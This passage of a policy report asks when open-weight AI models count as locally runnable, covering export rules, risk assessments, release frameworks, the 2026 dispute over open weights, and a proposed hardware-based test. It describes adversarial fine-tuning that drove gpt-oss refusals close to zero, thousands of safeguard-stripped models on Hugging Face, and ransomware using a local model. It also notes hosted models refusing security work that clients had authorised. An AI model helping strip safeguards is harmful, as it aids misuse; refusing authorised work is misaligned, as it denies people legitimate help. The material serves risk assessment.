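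The quantities in the 2025 rule also reflect a concern with training. One exception allowed a customer in most countries outside the group of concern to receive chips with a combined score of 26.9 million each year without a licence, or about 1,700 H200s. The bureau considered such quantities well below what a company would need to train the most advanced models, but 16 H200s are enough to run Kimi K3.

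The rule also allowed approved foreign data centres to rent out chips for inference. The Commerce Department has since moved to restrict some rentals, issuing a regulation in November 2026 on China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Such limits could make it harder for someone in China to rent the two servers that Kimi K3 needs, but they don't affect a customer in the United States who rents the same machines.

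## How risk assessments and release policies treat hardware

Developers, governments and outside experts also assess open-weight models where no law requires it. Most of them examine how much harm an attacker could do with a model, but few examine what hardware the attacker would need. This omission matters more when a model looks dangerous, because the assessor then has to decide whether the cost of running it reduces the danger. A model that looks safe even when an attacker has plenty of hardware is also safe when the attacker has only a laptop.

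### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained gpt-oss-120b further. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They also trained it to do better at biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking, with puzzles from security competitions.

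OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for both biological and hacking risks. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On a set of outside tests, the two models scored about the same. In hacking, gpt-oss scored below o3, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

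The study assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. That budget is for training, but anyone who has it can also pay to run the model. A million dollars would cover about 21 months' rent on the machine that Hyperstack offers for Kimi K3, and gpt-oss-120b needs far less hardware. The study therefore assumes the attacker has more or less whatever machine the model requires, which is a sound choice for a worst-case test that the model passes.

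The evaluation group METR reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. According to METR (2025), one recommendation was that OpenAI specify how much computing power, expertise and data it assumed "low-resource actors" would have. In response, OpenAI published its description of the attacker with the seven-figure budget, so the study doesn't cover attackers with less money.

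METR also asked how scores changed when the model did more work on each question. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on the answer made no difference. In hacking, more attempts can help because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, such as one searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A local machine suits private work because no provider sees the failed attempts. If each attempt took an hour, 367 of them would take about 15 days.

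The study's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models is weaker. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, and the team concluded that publishing the gpt-oss weights would add little risk. Like Meta's comparison of Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3, this one does not account for the hardware each model needs. A Mac with 128 GB of memory can hold the 65 GB of gpt-oss-120b, but not the 362 GB that DeepSeek-R1 takes up at 4 bits.

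The team acknowledges this gap in its list of limitations, writing that it treated test scores as the only factor in a model's added risk and that ease of inference might also matter. It also tested only the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It found that this model falls short of "High", which should also hold for the weaker gpt-oss-20b. But nobody checked whether gpt-oss-20b gave people with 16 GB laptops abilities that no other model of its size could offer.

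The comparison with o3 doesn't depend on anyone's hardware, so none of this makes the release decision wrong. But it would matter for a model that exceeded the threshold, and the team expects that even small open models may do so if progress continues at a similar pace.

### How few models get such a test

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported this kind of hostile fine-tuning before release.

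*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, argues that developers still use tests designed for hosted models, which miss the risks particular to open weights. The review proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches and checks for them in 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. That family may well be gpt-oss, since few other developers test their models against hostile fine-tuning.

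For most open-weight models, then, an assessor has no evidence that a well-funded attacker would fail. An assessor who argues instead that few people have the hardware to run the model needs evidence for that too, and the test reports seldom include it.

### What developers' own frameworks say

Several developers have written frameworks that set out when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's framework defines "High" capability in biology as giving meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological threats. The definition, as Wallace and colleagues give it, doesn't mention the novice's hardware. OpenAI told METR that it decides through a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and available safeguards. The threat models could cover hardware, but METR reports that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for the "High" rating, so outsiders can't tell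 whether OpenAI takes hardware into account.

Outsiders also learn little from a framework if the developer doesn't report the results of applying it. CFG noted in 2025 that Meta had released its Llama 4 models without publishing any assessment of them against its own framework.

The clearest statement about hardware is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese company Z.AI, maker of the GLM models, wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. They accept that open weights can make misuse easier, especially where a model is cheap to run. They see a higher barrier to misusing the largest models, because "substantial compute and technical expertise are needed to serve and fine-tune" them, and conclude that the risk from such models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers.

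They divide possible attackers into four groups:

| Group | What its members can do | Hardware mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | use existing programs and published tricks for getting past refusals | none |
| Skilled developers | fine-tune and edit models with public tools | a single server or workstation ("single-node compute") |
| Professional teams | retrain a model fully and build agents around it | none |
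| Well-resourced actors | work at the level of a model developer | comparable to a developer's |

The framework is a good start, but it gives no figures for memory, speed or cost, and its groups mix up skill with equipment. Kimi K3 needs two eight-chip servers to run at full quality, so a skilled developer with one server couldn't run it that way, but an ordinary user with a credit card could rent both.

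Tse and colleagues also warn that the groups affect each other. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to "download and run directly". Ordinary users can do this with gpt-oss-20b but not with the largest models, because each user still needs a machine that can run the model, even if someone else has removed its safeguards. A copy of GLM-5.2 without safeguards still takes up about 400 GB at 4 bits.

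A professional team can lower the hardware barrier too, by compressing the model or distilling it into a smaller one. The framework lists both techniques among the changes that developers should test for before release, but only as ways of damaging a model's safeguards. It doesn't discuss how they also let more people run the model.

The framework recommends lighter checks, such as simplified testing, for models well below the frontier, which includes nearly all small models. If frontier models become able to help with a serious attack, a model that runs on a laptop may well have the same ability about a year later. By then it would be far enough behind the frontier to qualify for simplified testing, but many more people could use it than could use the first model. The framework partly guards against this by telling developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses a fixed "red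 line", wherever the frontier is, but simplified testing might miss that a model has crossed it.

Under the framework, developers should also repeat their tests after a material change in a model's training, design, tools or form of release. New software that makes a published model run eight times faster on a gaming graphics card, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Flash, wouldn't trigger a new test.

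### NTIA's plan to monitor open models

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, supported openness and proposed a way for the government to actively monitor open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule out future ones (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA's *Recommendations* ask the government to list specific risks. Each risk would have at least one leading indicator (a sign that it is approaching), a threshold for that indicator, and possible responses if the indicator reaches the threshold. One leading indicator is what the best hosted models can do, since open-weight models tend to catch up with them. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway", because restrictions on open weights work best before an ability appears in a published model.

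NTIA also lists ten factors for deciding which models need attention:

- the number of parameters
- the computing resources needed for training
- the training data
- the model's design and training methods
- the range of tasks it can perform
- specific harmful uses
- how many people and organisations use it or feel its effects
- abilities that nobody trained it for
- its test results
- the kinds of information it can process, such as text, images or genetic data

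The hardware needed to run the model is not among them. The parameter count comes closest, but NTIA treats it as a rough sign of ability. CFG does the same when it points out that some of the ten most downloaded text models are about 400 times larger than others. For these purposes, a larger model is more worrying, even though it is also harder to run.

To show that parameter counts go out of date as a measure of ability, NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. The executive order then in force covered only the larger model. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the older model's weights take up about 38 GB, which is too big for any gaming card. The newer model came out nine months later with roughly the same ability, and its weights take up about 4 GB, which fits on a phone.

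NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* acknowledges that many capable open models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The report's scope made locally runnable models easy to overlook. NTIA also observed that people can make deepfake videos on a personal computer.

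The government does not appear to have published the indicators and thresholds that NTIA asked for. Six months after the NTIA report came out, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. MacCarthy describes the administration's later safety review of AI models as voluntary and secretive, and says it apparently excludes open-weight models. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, defends the exemption. It argues that a reviewer can examine a hosted model as a finished product, with known safeguards and a known host, whereas an open-weight model can be changed after it is published. This is a reason to test modified and compressed copies as well as the original, rather than to skip testing altogether.

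AISI's work covers part of NTIA's plan. AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed models in hacking, which indicates how much time there is to prepare before open-weight models catch up. However, these estimates apply to people who have access to a server.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

These technical questions became a public dispute after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Within a week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back their competitors. Officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

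On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". This is accurate for gpt-oss-20b, but only people with two eight-chip servers can run Kimi K3, the model that set off the dispute. The signatories seem aware of the problem, because they also ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power.

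Their main security argument also depends on hardware. They say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness lets many teams find and fix flaws. A large bank can run a model like Kimi K3 on its own servers. A small hospital can't, so it would have to use a hosted version, which gives it less of the control they promise in the letter. The cost of hardware therefore prevents defenders as well as attackers from running these models. It may hurt defenders more, since every organisation needs protection while a single well-equipped group can attack many of them.

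Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that the company had never called for a ban. In the post on Anthropic's website, he argues that a ban on use by American businesses would do little for security, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- acting against large-scale distillation of American models
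- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". He raises the problems of monitoring and withdrawing dangerous models but doesn't discuss what an attacker would need to run one. His testing proposal is based on a model's capabilities, so a small model and a huge one with the same dangerous ability would presumably face the same test. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the ability exists.

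A year earlier, Amodei had put much more weight on hardware. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, an interviewer asked him whether free models threatened Anthropic's business. He called open source a "red herring", because these are big models that are hard to run and "ultimately you have to host it on the cloud". The two positions are compatible, since a criminal can rent a cloud machine whose owner never looks at the prompts. But if the largest models do have to run in the cloud, someone can cut off a user, and the difference between open and hosted models is smaller than the 2026 post implies. If they can run elsewhere, Amodei overstated his commercial argument in 2025.

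Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models. The letter's signatories include Nvidia, AMD and Dell, which sell hardware for running open models, and CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent it out.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses both kinds of model, takes a more detached view in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that nobody can limit how fast a model works on someone else's hardware. It thinks that restricting weights would raise costs for less capable attackers but do very little against those who could train or steal a model. It also expects that owning hardware will soon be cheaper than paying per token for many simple and mid-range jobs. If so, more businesses will, for ordinary reasons, buy machines that can run open models, and the hardware will become easier to find second-hand or to misuse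 at work.

### Where people have run models to cause harm

The best-documented misuse of local models involves images. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) says that people who make sexual images of children with AI favour open models because these run offline on their own devices, where there is little opportunity for moderation. Many image models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so an ordinary gaming card can run them, and the cost of hardware does almost nothing to prevent this crime.

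Casper also counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been fine-tuned to remove their safeguards, so a user without technical skill can easily find one. The count doesn't measure how many people use these models to do harm, and some people use them for legitimate work. Security testers at Mishcon de Reya, for instance, say that hosted models often refuse tasks that a client has authorised, and that running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do them.

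The best-known example with text models is PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write its own scripts. The security company ESET reported finding it in August 2025, and it turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. PromptLock sent its requests to the model through Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The model did not have to run on the victim's machine, because the ransomware could contact a server the attacker controlled. An assessor would therefore have needed to consider the attacker's hardware, even if most victims' computers were too weak to run the model. One machine with 16 GB of memory could support attacks on many victims, though slowly.

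The public record contains far more cases of people misusing hosted models than local ones. This is only weak evidence that local misuse is rare, because companies that host models can read the logs and publish what they find, while investigators learn that someone used a local model only if they seize the computer or, as with PromptLock, obtain the malware.

### Should an assessment give credit for hardware costs?

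One view is that hardware is a real barrier, and that ignoring it exaggerates the danger of the largest models. Tse and colleagues take this view, saying that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The opposing view is that the hardware cost of a given level of capability falls so quickly that assessors should disregard it when deciding on a permanent release.

The hardware barrier looks highest for an attacker who wants to avoid all supervision. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on its simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 through a provider, which can log the requests. Running the model on eight workstation cards of one's own would cost about $106,000 for the cards alone, about the price of 2,300 such runs. An assessment is unrealistic if it assumes an attacker can have both the provider's low price and the privacy of their own machine.

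Renting a bare machine comes close to offering both, and running Kimi K3 on one for an evening costs $256. Risk assessments should therefore give almost no weight to hardware costs for a harm that a single group could cause with a few answers from a model, such as a biological attack. They should give these costs more weight when the harm depends on thousands of people each running a model, or on agents that work for weeks, because the rent adds up.

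How long the barrier lasts can be estimated roughly. If the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every 3.5 months, as the densing law suggests, and hardware costs rise in proportion to size, then:

months until affordable = 3.5 × log₂(cost today / attacker's budget)

The cost for GLM-5.2 is $106,000 today, about 16 times the $6,599 price of one RTX 5090. That cost halves every three and a half months, so an attacker who can afford only one of those cards would have to wait 14 months. An attacker with $1,000 would have to wait nearly two years. A doubling of hardware prices would add only three and a half months to either wait.

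The estimate assumes that somebody will release the smaller model. Apart from compression, GLM-5.2 itself will not get much smaller. The best argument for the first view is therefore that an assessor can treat hardware costs as a barrier for a large model today and judge each smaller successor when it arrives. But publishing the large model helps others make the small one. Anyone with enough computing power can distil an open-weight model on their own servers, where no provider will notice, and publish the result without asking whoever approved the original. An assessor who treats hardware costs as a barrier should therefore count the smaller models likely to follow as part of the release.

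The value of the remaining delay depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. In 14 months, they could find and fix many of the software flaws that a model like GLM-5.2 could exploit, provided that organisations install the fixes. The delay may achieve little in biology, since building defences against an engineered virus would take several years at best, according to Amodei.

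## What a workable definition would state

Most laws and risk assessments don't specify the hardware a model needs, but people writing for other purposes have had to. A draft treaty limits how many AI chips anyone may own without monitoring. Forecasters who bet on when a phone will run a given model also have to agree on what would settle the bet.

### A treaty limit on unmonitored chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far smarter than people. Under the treaty, governments would monitor every group of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory and cost about $500,000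 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they share a site, work together or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, so an owner couldn't avoid monitoring by spreading a cluster over several machines.

The limit implies that a model is locally runnable if a person can run it on a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring. By that standard, Kimi K3 is slightly too large, because its 1.56 TB of published weights don't fit within the 1,280 GB memory limit. Sixteen H200s can run it and have no more computing power than 16 H100s, but their 2,256 GB of memory would put them over the limit. An owner could keep at most nine H200s unmonitored.

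A compressed copy would get around this. The 3-bit version of Kimi K3 that the WASTE program runs takes up 982 GiB (about 1,054 GB), so its weights would fit on an unmonitored cluster. GLM-5.2 would also escape monitoring on the eight workstation cards described earlier, which have 768 GB of memory between them.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit with training in mind. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the threshold above which a training run would need approval, and two years to reach 10^24, the threshold above which the treaty would ban it. They accept that governments can't stop people from using weights that developers have already released. The treaty's figures are therefore a poor guide to who can run a model, since they don't distinguish a half-million-dollar cluster from a laptop.

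Scher and colleagues call the numbers in their proposed treaty guesses, and the treaty's procedure for changing them is more useful than the numbers themselves. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the size limit for unmonitored clusters immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

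### Controls that need a cooperative provider

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways governments could monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that 15 already have the necessary technology in commercial use. In judging readiness, Ansari assumes a cooperative company and users of low to medium capability. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in the ratings and does not rate them separately.

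The paper distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends requests and anyone who fine-tunes it. On a home computer, one person can be the deployer, the user and the fine-tuner. A control that depends on an honest deployer then depends on the person it is meant to restrain. Separating these roles clarifies what "no intermediary" should mean, but a regulator would still have to set the memory, speed and quality thresholds for a model to count as running.

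Researchers sometimes define local models by parameter count. Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted models as local if they had at most 20 billion active parameters. That limit would exclude Muse Glimmer, a dense model that runs on one gaming card, and include DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters but is far too large for any gaming card.

### How forecasters word the question

Forecasting questions have to be more exact because somebody wins or loses when they resolve. The most complete example is *Open "Nano Banana Pro"‑Level Model on a Gaming GPU by 2028?* on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. It concerns an open-weight rival to one of Google's image generators. The model has to run on a gaming card with at most 24 GB of memory or an Apple computer with at most 64 GB. Someone must publish a reproducible demonstration that doesn't rely on a remote server.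 Quantization is allowed, but making an image should take minutes rather than days.

The conditions still don't clearly require the leaderboard and the home demonstration to use the same version of the model. A leaderboard could test the full model on a server while the demonstration used a heavily compressed copy. One optional criterion sets a threshold of 95 percent of the Google model's score, but that measures how close the open model is to the frontier, not how much ability it lost in compression. The question also lists Nvidia's whole 50 series as an example of cards with 24 GB or less, although the RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

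Manifold's question *What year will an o3-mini level model first run on a phone?* at first required only a "reasonable consumer phone" and scores comparable to those of o3-mini, an OpenAI model. A user asked whether one token a second would be fast enough, and another suggested the speed of human speech. The question's creator then set a minimum of 2 tokens a second.

A commenter later cited a company's claim to have run an aggressively compressed version of gpt-oss-20b on a phone. The author replied that this probably wouldn't count until someone had benchmarked the compressed version. The question now had a speed requirement and, informally, a quality requirement, each added because someone proposed a case that the original wording couldn't settle. It still sets no minimum context length, so a model with room for only a short exchange could qualify.

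Other forecasting questions either leave hardware out or ask forecasters to predict it. In Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude*, forecasters predict when the public will be able to download a model trained with a given multiple of GPT-4's compute. A model counts even if nobody can run it at home. Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?* sets a score, such as 70 percent on MMLU, and asks how many gigabytes the smallest model to reach it will need. Traders expected 1.83 GB.

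### A combined test

No law or assessment discussed so far uses the following test. It is a new synthesis of the criteria for memory, precision, speed and cost:

A model is locally runnable for a given task and hardware class if a publicly available version completes the task on user-controlled hardware of that class. It must do so with the context the task needs, within a stated time, and with at least a stated share of the full model's success rate.

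The time limit applies to the whole task because speeds in tokens per second are easy to misread. NVIDIA advertises 20,000 tokens a second for Muse Glimmer on a single chip, while Meta measured 74.9 on an RTX 5090. A chip generating one token at a time for one user at NVIDIA's speed would have to read the 16.8 GB of weights 20,000 times a second, which would require nearly 190 times the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's figure almost certainly includes prompt reading or adds up many simultaneous requests.

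The bandwidth bound can also underestimate speed. It gives Muse Glimmer at most 107 tokens a second on the RTX 5090, but Meta reached 233.4 with speculative decoding. A small "drafter" model proposes a block of 16 tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. The output is the same as without the drafter. Timing the whole task captures this gain without any change to a formula.

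The definition should set the context length by what the task needs, which may be much less than the advertised maximum. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 90.4 with its full context of a million tokens and 91.2 when the software shortened the context each time it reached 300,000 tokens.

These sample values show how the test could work for two tasks:

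| | Long question-and-answer session | Multi-day software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 20 linked questions about a set of documents | a large programming project |
| Context | 65,536 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Time limit | 8 hours for the session | 3 days for each attempt |
| Share of the full model's success rate | 90 percent | 50 percent |

The assumed session has 12,000 tokens of documents and questions, and 2,500 tokens for each answer, including the model's reasoning. The answers total 50,000 tokens. At 2 tokens a second, the minimum in the phone question, the model takes just under seven hours to write them.

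The agent has a lower required share partly because it can try again. A copy that succeeds half as often as the full model needs twice as many attempts on average, which an attacker working in private might accept. Testing costs are the other reason. If the full model succeeds at a rate p, and q is the lowest rate that would pass, a rough estimate of the attempts needed to tell them apart is:

attempts for each version = 4 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

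Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 succeeds 42 percent of the time on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks. A copy that kept 90 percent of that performance would succeed 37.8 percent of the time. Distinguishing those rates would take about 1,100 attempts by each version. At three days per attempt, one machine would need nine years to test the copy. If the copy had to keep only 50 percent, about 37 attempts would be enough, which would take 111 days on one machine or less than two weeks on ten. Questions take much less time to test. If the full model answers 80 percent correctly, about 230 questions can show whether a copy keeps 90 percent of that performance.

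The sample values also assume that the full model succeeds in at least one attempt in ten. If it never finishes the project, no version of it is locally runnable for that task.

Testers would need to check their settings. Meta's page for Muse Glimmer includes a sample command that reserves 131,072 tokens of context but divides them among four requests, so each gets 32,768. Meta warns that a request that runs out of context produces no answer and no error message. A tester who missed this would mark the missing answers as wrong and might conclude that a dangerous model had failed the test.

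### Three models under three definitions

The table applies the combined test to home computers, meaning machines with one gaming card of up to 32 GB or laptops with up to 64 GB of shared memory. "Unknown" means that no published result discussed here measures the task under all the test's conditions.

| Model | Downloadable | Fits on one 32 GB gaming card at 4 bits | Combined test: long session | Combined test: multi-day agent |
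|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown |
| Muse Glimmer | Yes | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | No | No on a 64 GB laptop; unknown with a gaming card | No on a 64 GB laptop; unknown with a gaming card |

Kimi K3 shows how the first two definitions differ. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that developers can download the model and deploy it locally. Deploying it requires servers, however. The download test shows that Moonshot can't withdraw the model, but not who can use it.

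The card test excludes Kimi K3 from the laptop because its weights are too large for a gaming card. WASTE avoids that limit by reading the weights from the laptop's drive, but it is too slow to pass the combined test. It would need about 49 hours for the eight-hour session, and over three days just to read the agent's 131,072 tokens.

A longer time limit could change the result for the session. The laptop could finish within three days, and the decision would then depend on how much ability the 3-bit copy keeps. WASTE's developers report on Moonshot AI's download page an error of 19.4 percent in the compressed expert weights, but that figure doesn't translate directly into a loss on a task. Until someone tests the copy on the task, an assessor with a three-day limit should mark Kimi K3 as unknown for the session, although it definitely fails the card test.

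Desktop machines may do better. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports that a user ran a 2-bit copy that read 50 to 70 tokens a second. At those speeds, the session would take less than four hours. But "home lab" can mean anything from one old workstation to a rack of servers, so the result doesn't establish which hardware class is fast enough. Speed also doesn't measure the quality of the 2-bit copy.

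Muse Glimmer probably passes the long session. At 74.9 tokens a second, an RTX 5090 would write all 20 answers in about 11 minutes. Meta found that the smaller compressed version lost 1 percent on average across 15 benchmarks, well within the 10 percent allowed. The memory needed for the context can also be calculated. Only 13 of the model's 52 layers store the whole text, with two KV heads each, and the others cover only the last 2,048 tokens. By the cache formula, 131,072 tokens take about 0.85 GiB at one byte per number.

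Muse Glimmer exceeds Epoch AI's parameter limit but can still fit on a 24 GB card, because its weights, overhead and full context together need only about 18.5 GiB.

The agent task is harder to judge because Meta's model card reports no run lasting several days. Muse Glimmer scored 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 51.7 percent on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests work on the command line.

Compression is hardly an issue for gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI published the model at about 4 bits. But even the original may not be able to complete a multi-day project. If it can't, it would fail the combined test for agents but easily pass the card test, so a rule on autonomous hacking that relied on the card test would raise a false alarm.

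### Memory as a legal presumption

A lawmaker could fairly object that this test is too complex for a statute. Developers need to know before release whether a rule applies to them, and a small company can't spend months running agents to find out.

The law could instead have regulators presume that a model is locally runnable on a hardware class if the memory formula shows that it fits at 4 bits with a short context. Either side could then rebut the presumption with results from the combined test. For example, a developer might show that a model that fits on a gaming card can't do the task in question, or a regulator might show that a larger model can do it by also using the computer's ordinary memory. The EU's AI Act already uses a similar presumption for training compute.

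The presumption should lean towards including models, because a developer whose model is wrongly included has a strong reason to produce evidence, while nobody outside the regulator has much reason to challenge a wrongful exclusion. For an RTX 5090, this is a reason to use the short-context limit of about 53 billion parameters rather than the 23 billion that fit with 131,072 tokens and a cache like Qwen3-32B's. The higher limit would cause more false alarms for small developers, who may not be able to afford a rebuttal. The regulator could reduce this problem by running the tests itself or accepting results from similar models.

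### Testing the best public version

A workable definition would test the best version of a model that anyone has made public. Otherwise, developers could evade the definition by publishing only a very large file, or by releasing a poor compressed copy and pointing to its failures.

*PrismML fits 27B model on iPhone* describes how PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, compressed one of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter models from 54 GB to under 4 GB, or less than 1.2 bits per parameter, and released it for the iPhone 15 and later. To meet the definition, the compressed version would still have to keep the required share of the original's success rate.

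Holding a developer responsible for what a stranger does to its model may seem unfair. A regulator could limit the developer's duty to versions that exist at release or that anyone could make with standard tools, and take responsibility for checking later versions itself.

### Yearly reviews and a margin for progress

Any fixed values in a definition will go out of date. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the best score on the Artificial Analysis index for a model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, with no change in the hardware. The latest model fitted only because a programmer had published a copy compressed mostly to 2 bits. Rising hardware prices, such as the RTX 5090's in 2026, can have the opposite effect and reduce the number of models that count as locally runnable.

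A regulator should therefore review the values every year and allow for progress before the next review. The densing law's halving time of three and a half months gives a rough margin:

margin for one year = 2^(12 / 3.5) ≈ 11

If the limit were 53 billion parameters, the regulator would look at what models of up to about 570 billion parameters can do today, because a model small enough to run on the card might match them within the year. The margin applies to abilities, so the regulator shouldn't classify a 570-billion-parameter model itself as locally runnable in advance.

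This margin is large and uncertain, and using it to trigger a ban would cause many false alarms. It is better suited to deciding which defences to prepare. A temporary power like the one in the draft treaty would let a regulator respond to surprises between reviews by changing a threshold quickly, without making the change permanent.

### When to use a strict line

An assessor can report the lowest hardware class on which a model passes each task, rather than a yes-or-no answer. A yes-or-no answer would put a model that needs 33 GB in a different category from one that needs 31 GB, and would put Kimi K3 in the same category as a model that needs only one more gaming card. For the long session, the lowest class would probably be an ordinary laptop for gpt-oss-20b, a gaming card for Muse Glimmer, and two rented or purchased servers for Kimi K3 at its published precision. Kimi K3's class would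 change if someone showed that a compressed copy passes on less hardware.

Risk assessments and release decisions should use this graded form, because the people making them have to weigh how many attackers could afford each class of hardware and how soon a cheaper class might pass. It also helps defenders. A bank worried about fraud needs to know when ordinary laptops can run a capable model, while an agency worried about a single well-funded group should already be preparing for what models running on two servers can do.

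A strict line is better where the law attaches a duty to a model, such as testing before release or applying for an export licence, because developers and courts must be able to tell which side of the line the model is on. Forecasting questions also need a strict line so that they can be resolved.

Regulators can set the strict cutoff on the graded scale. A law might require extra testing for any model that passes a dangerous task on a gaming card or cheaper hardware. If gaming cards became too rare or too common for that cutoff to make sense, the regulator could move it to another hardware class and reuse the existing results.
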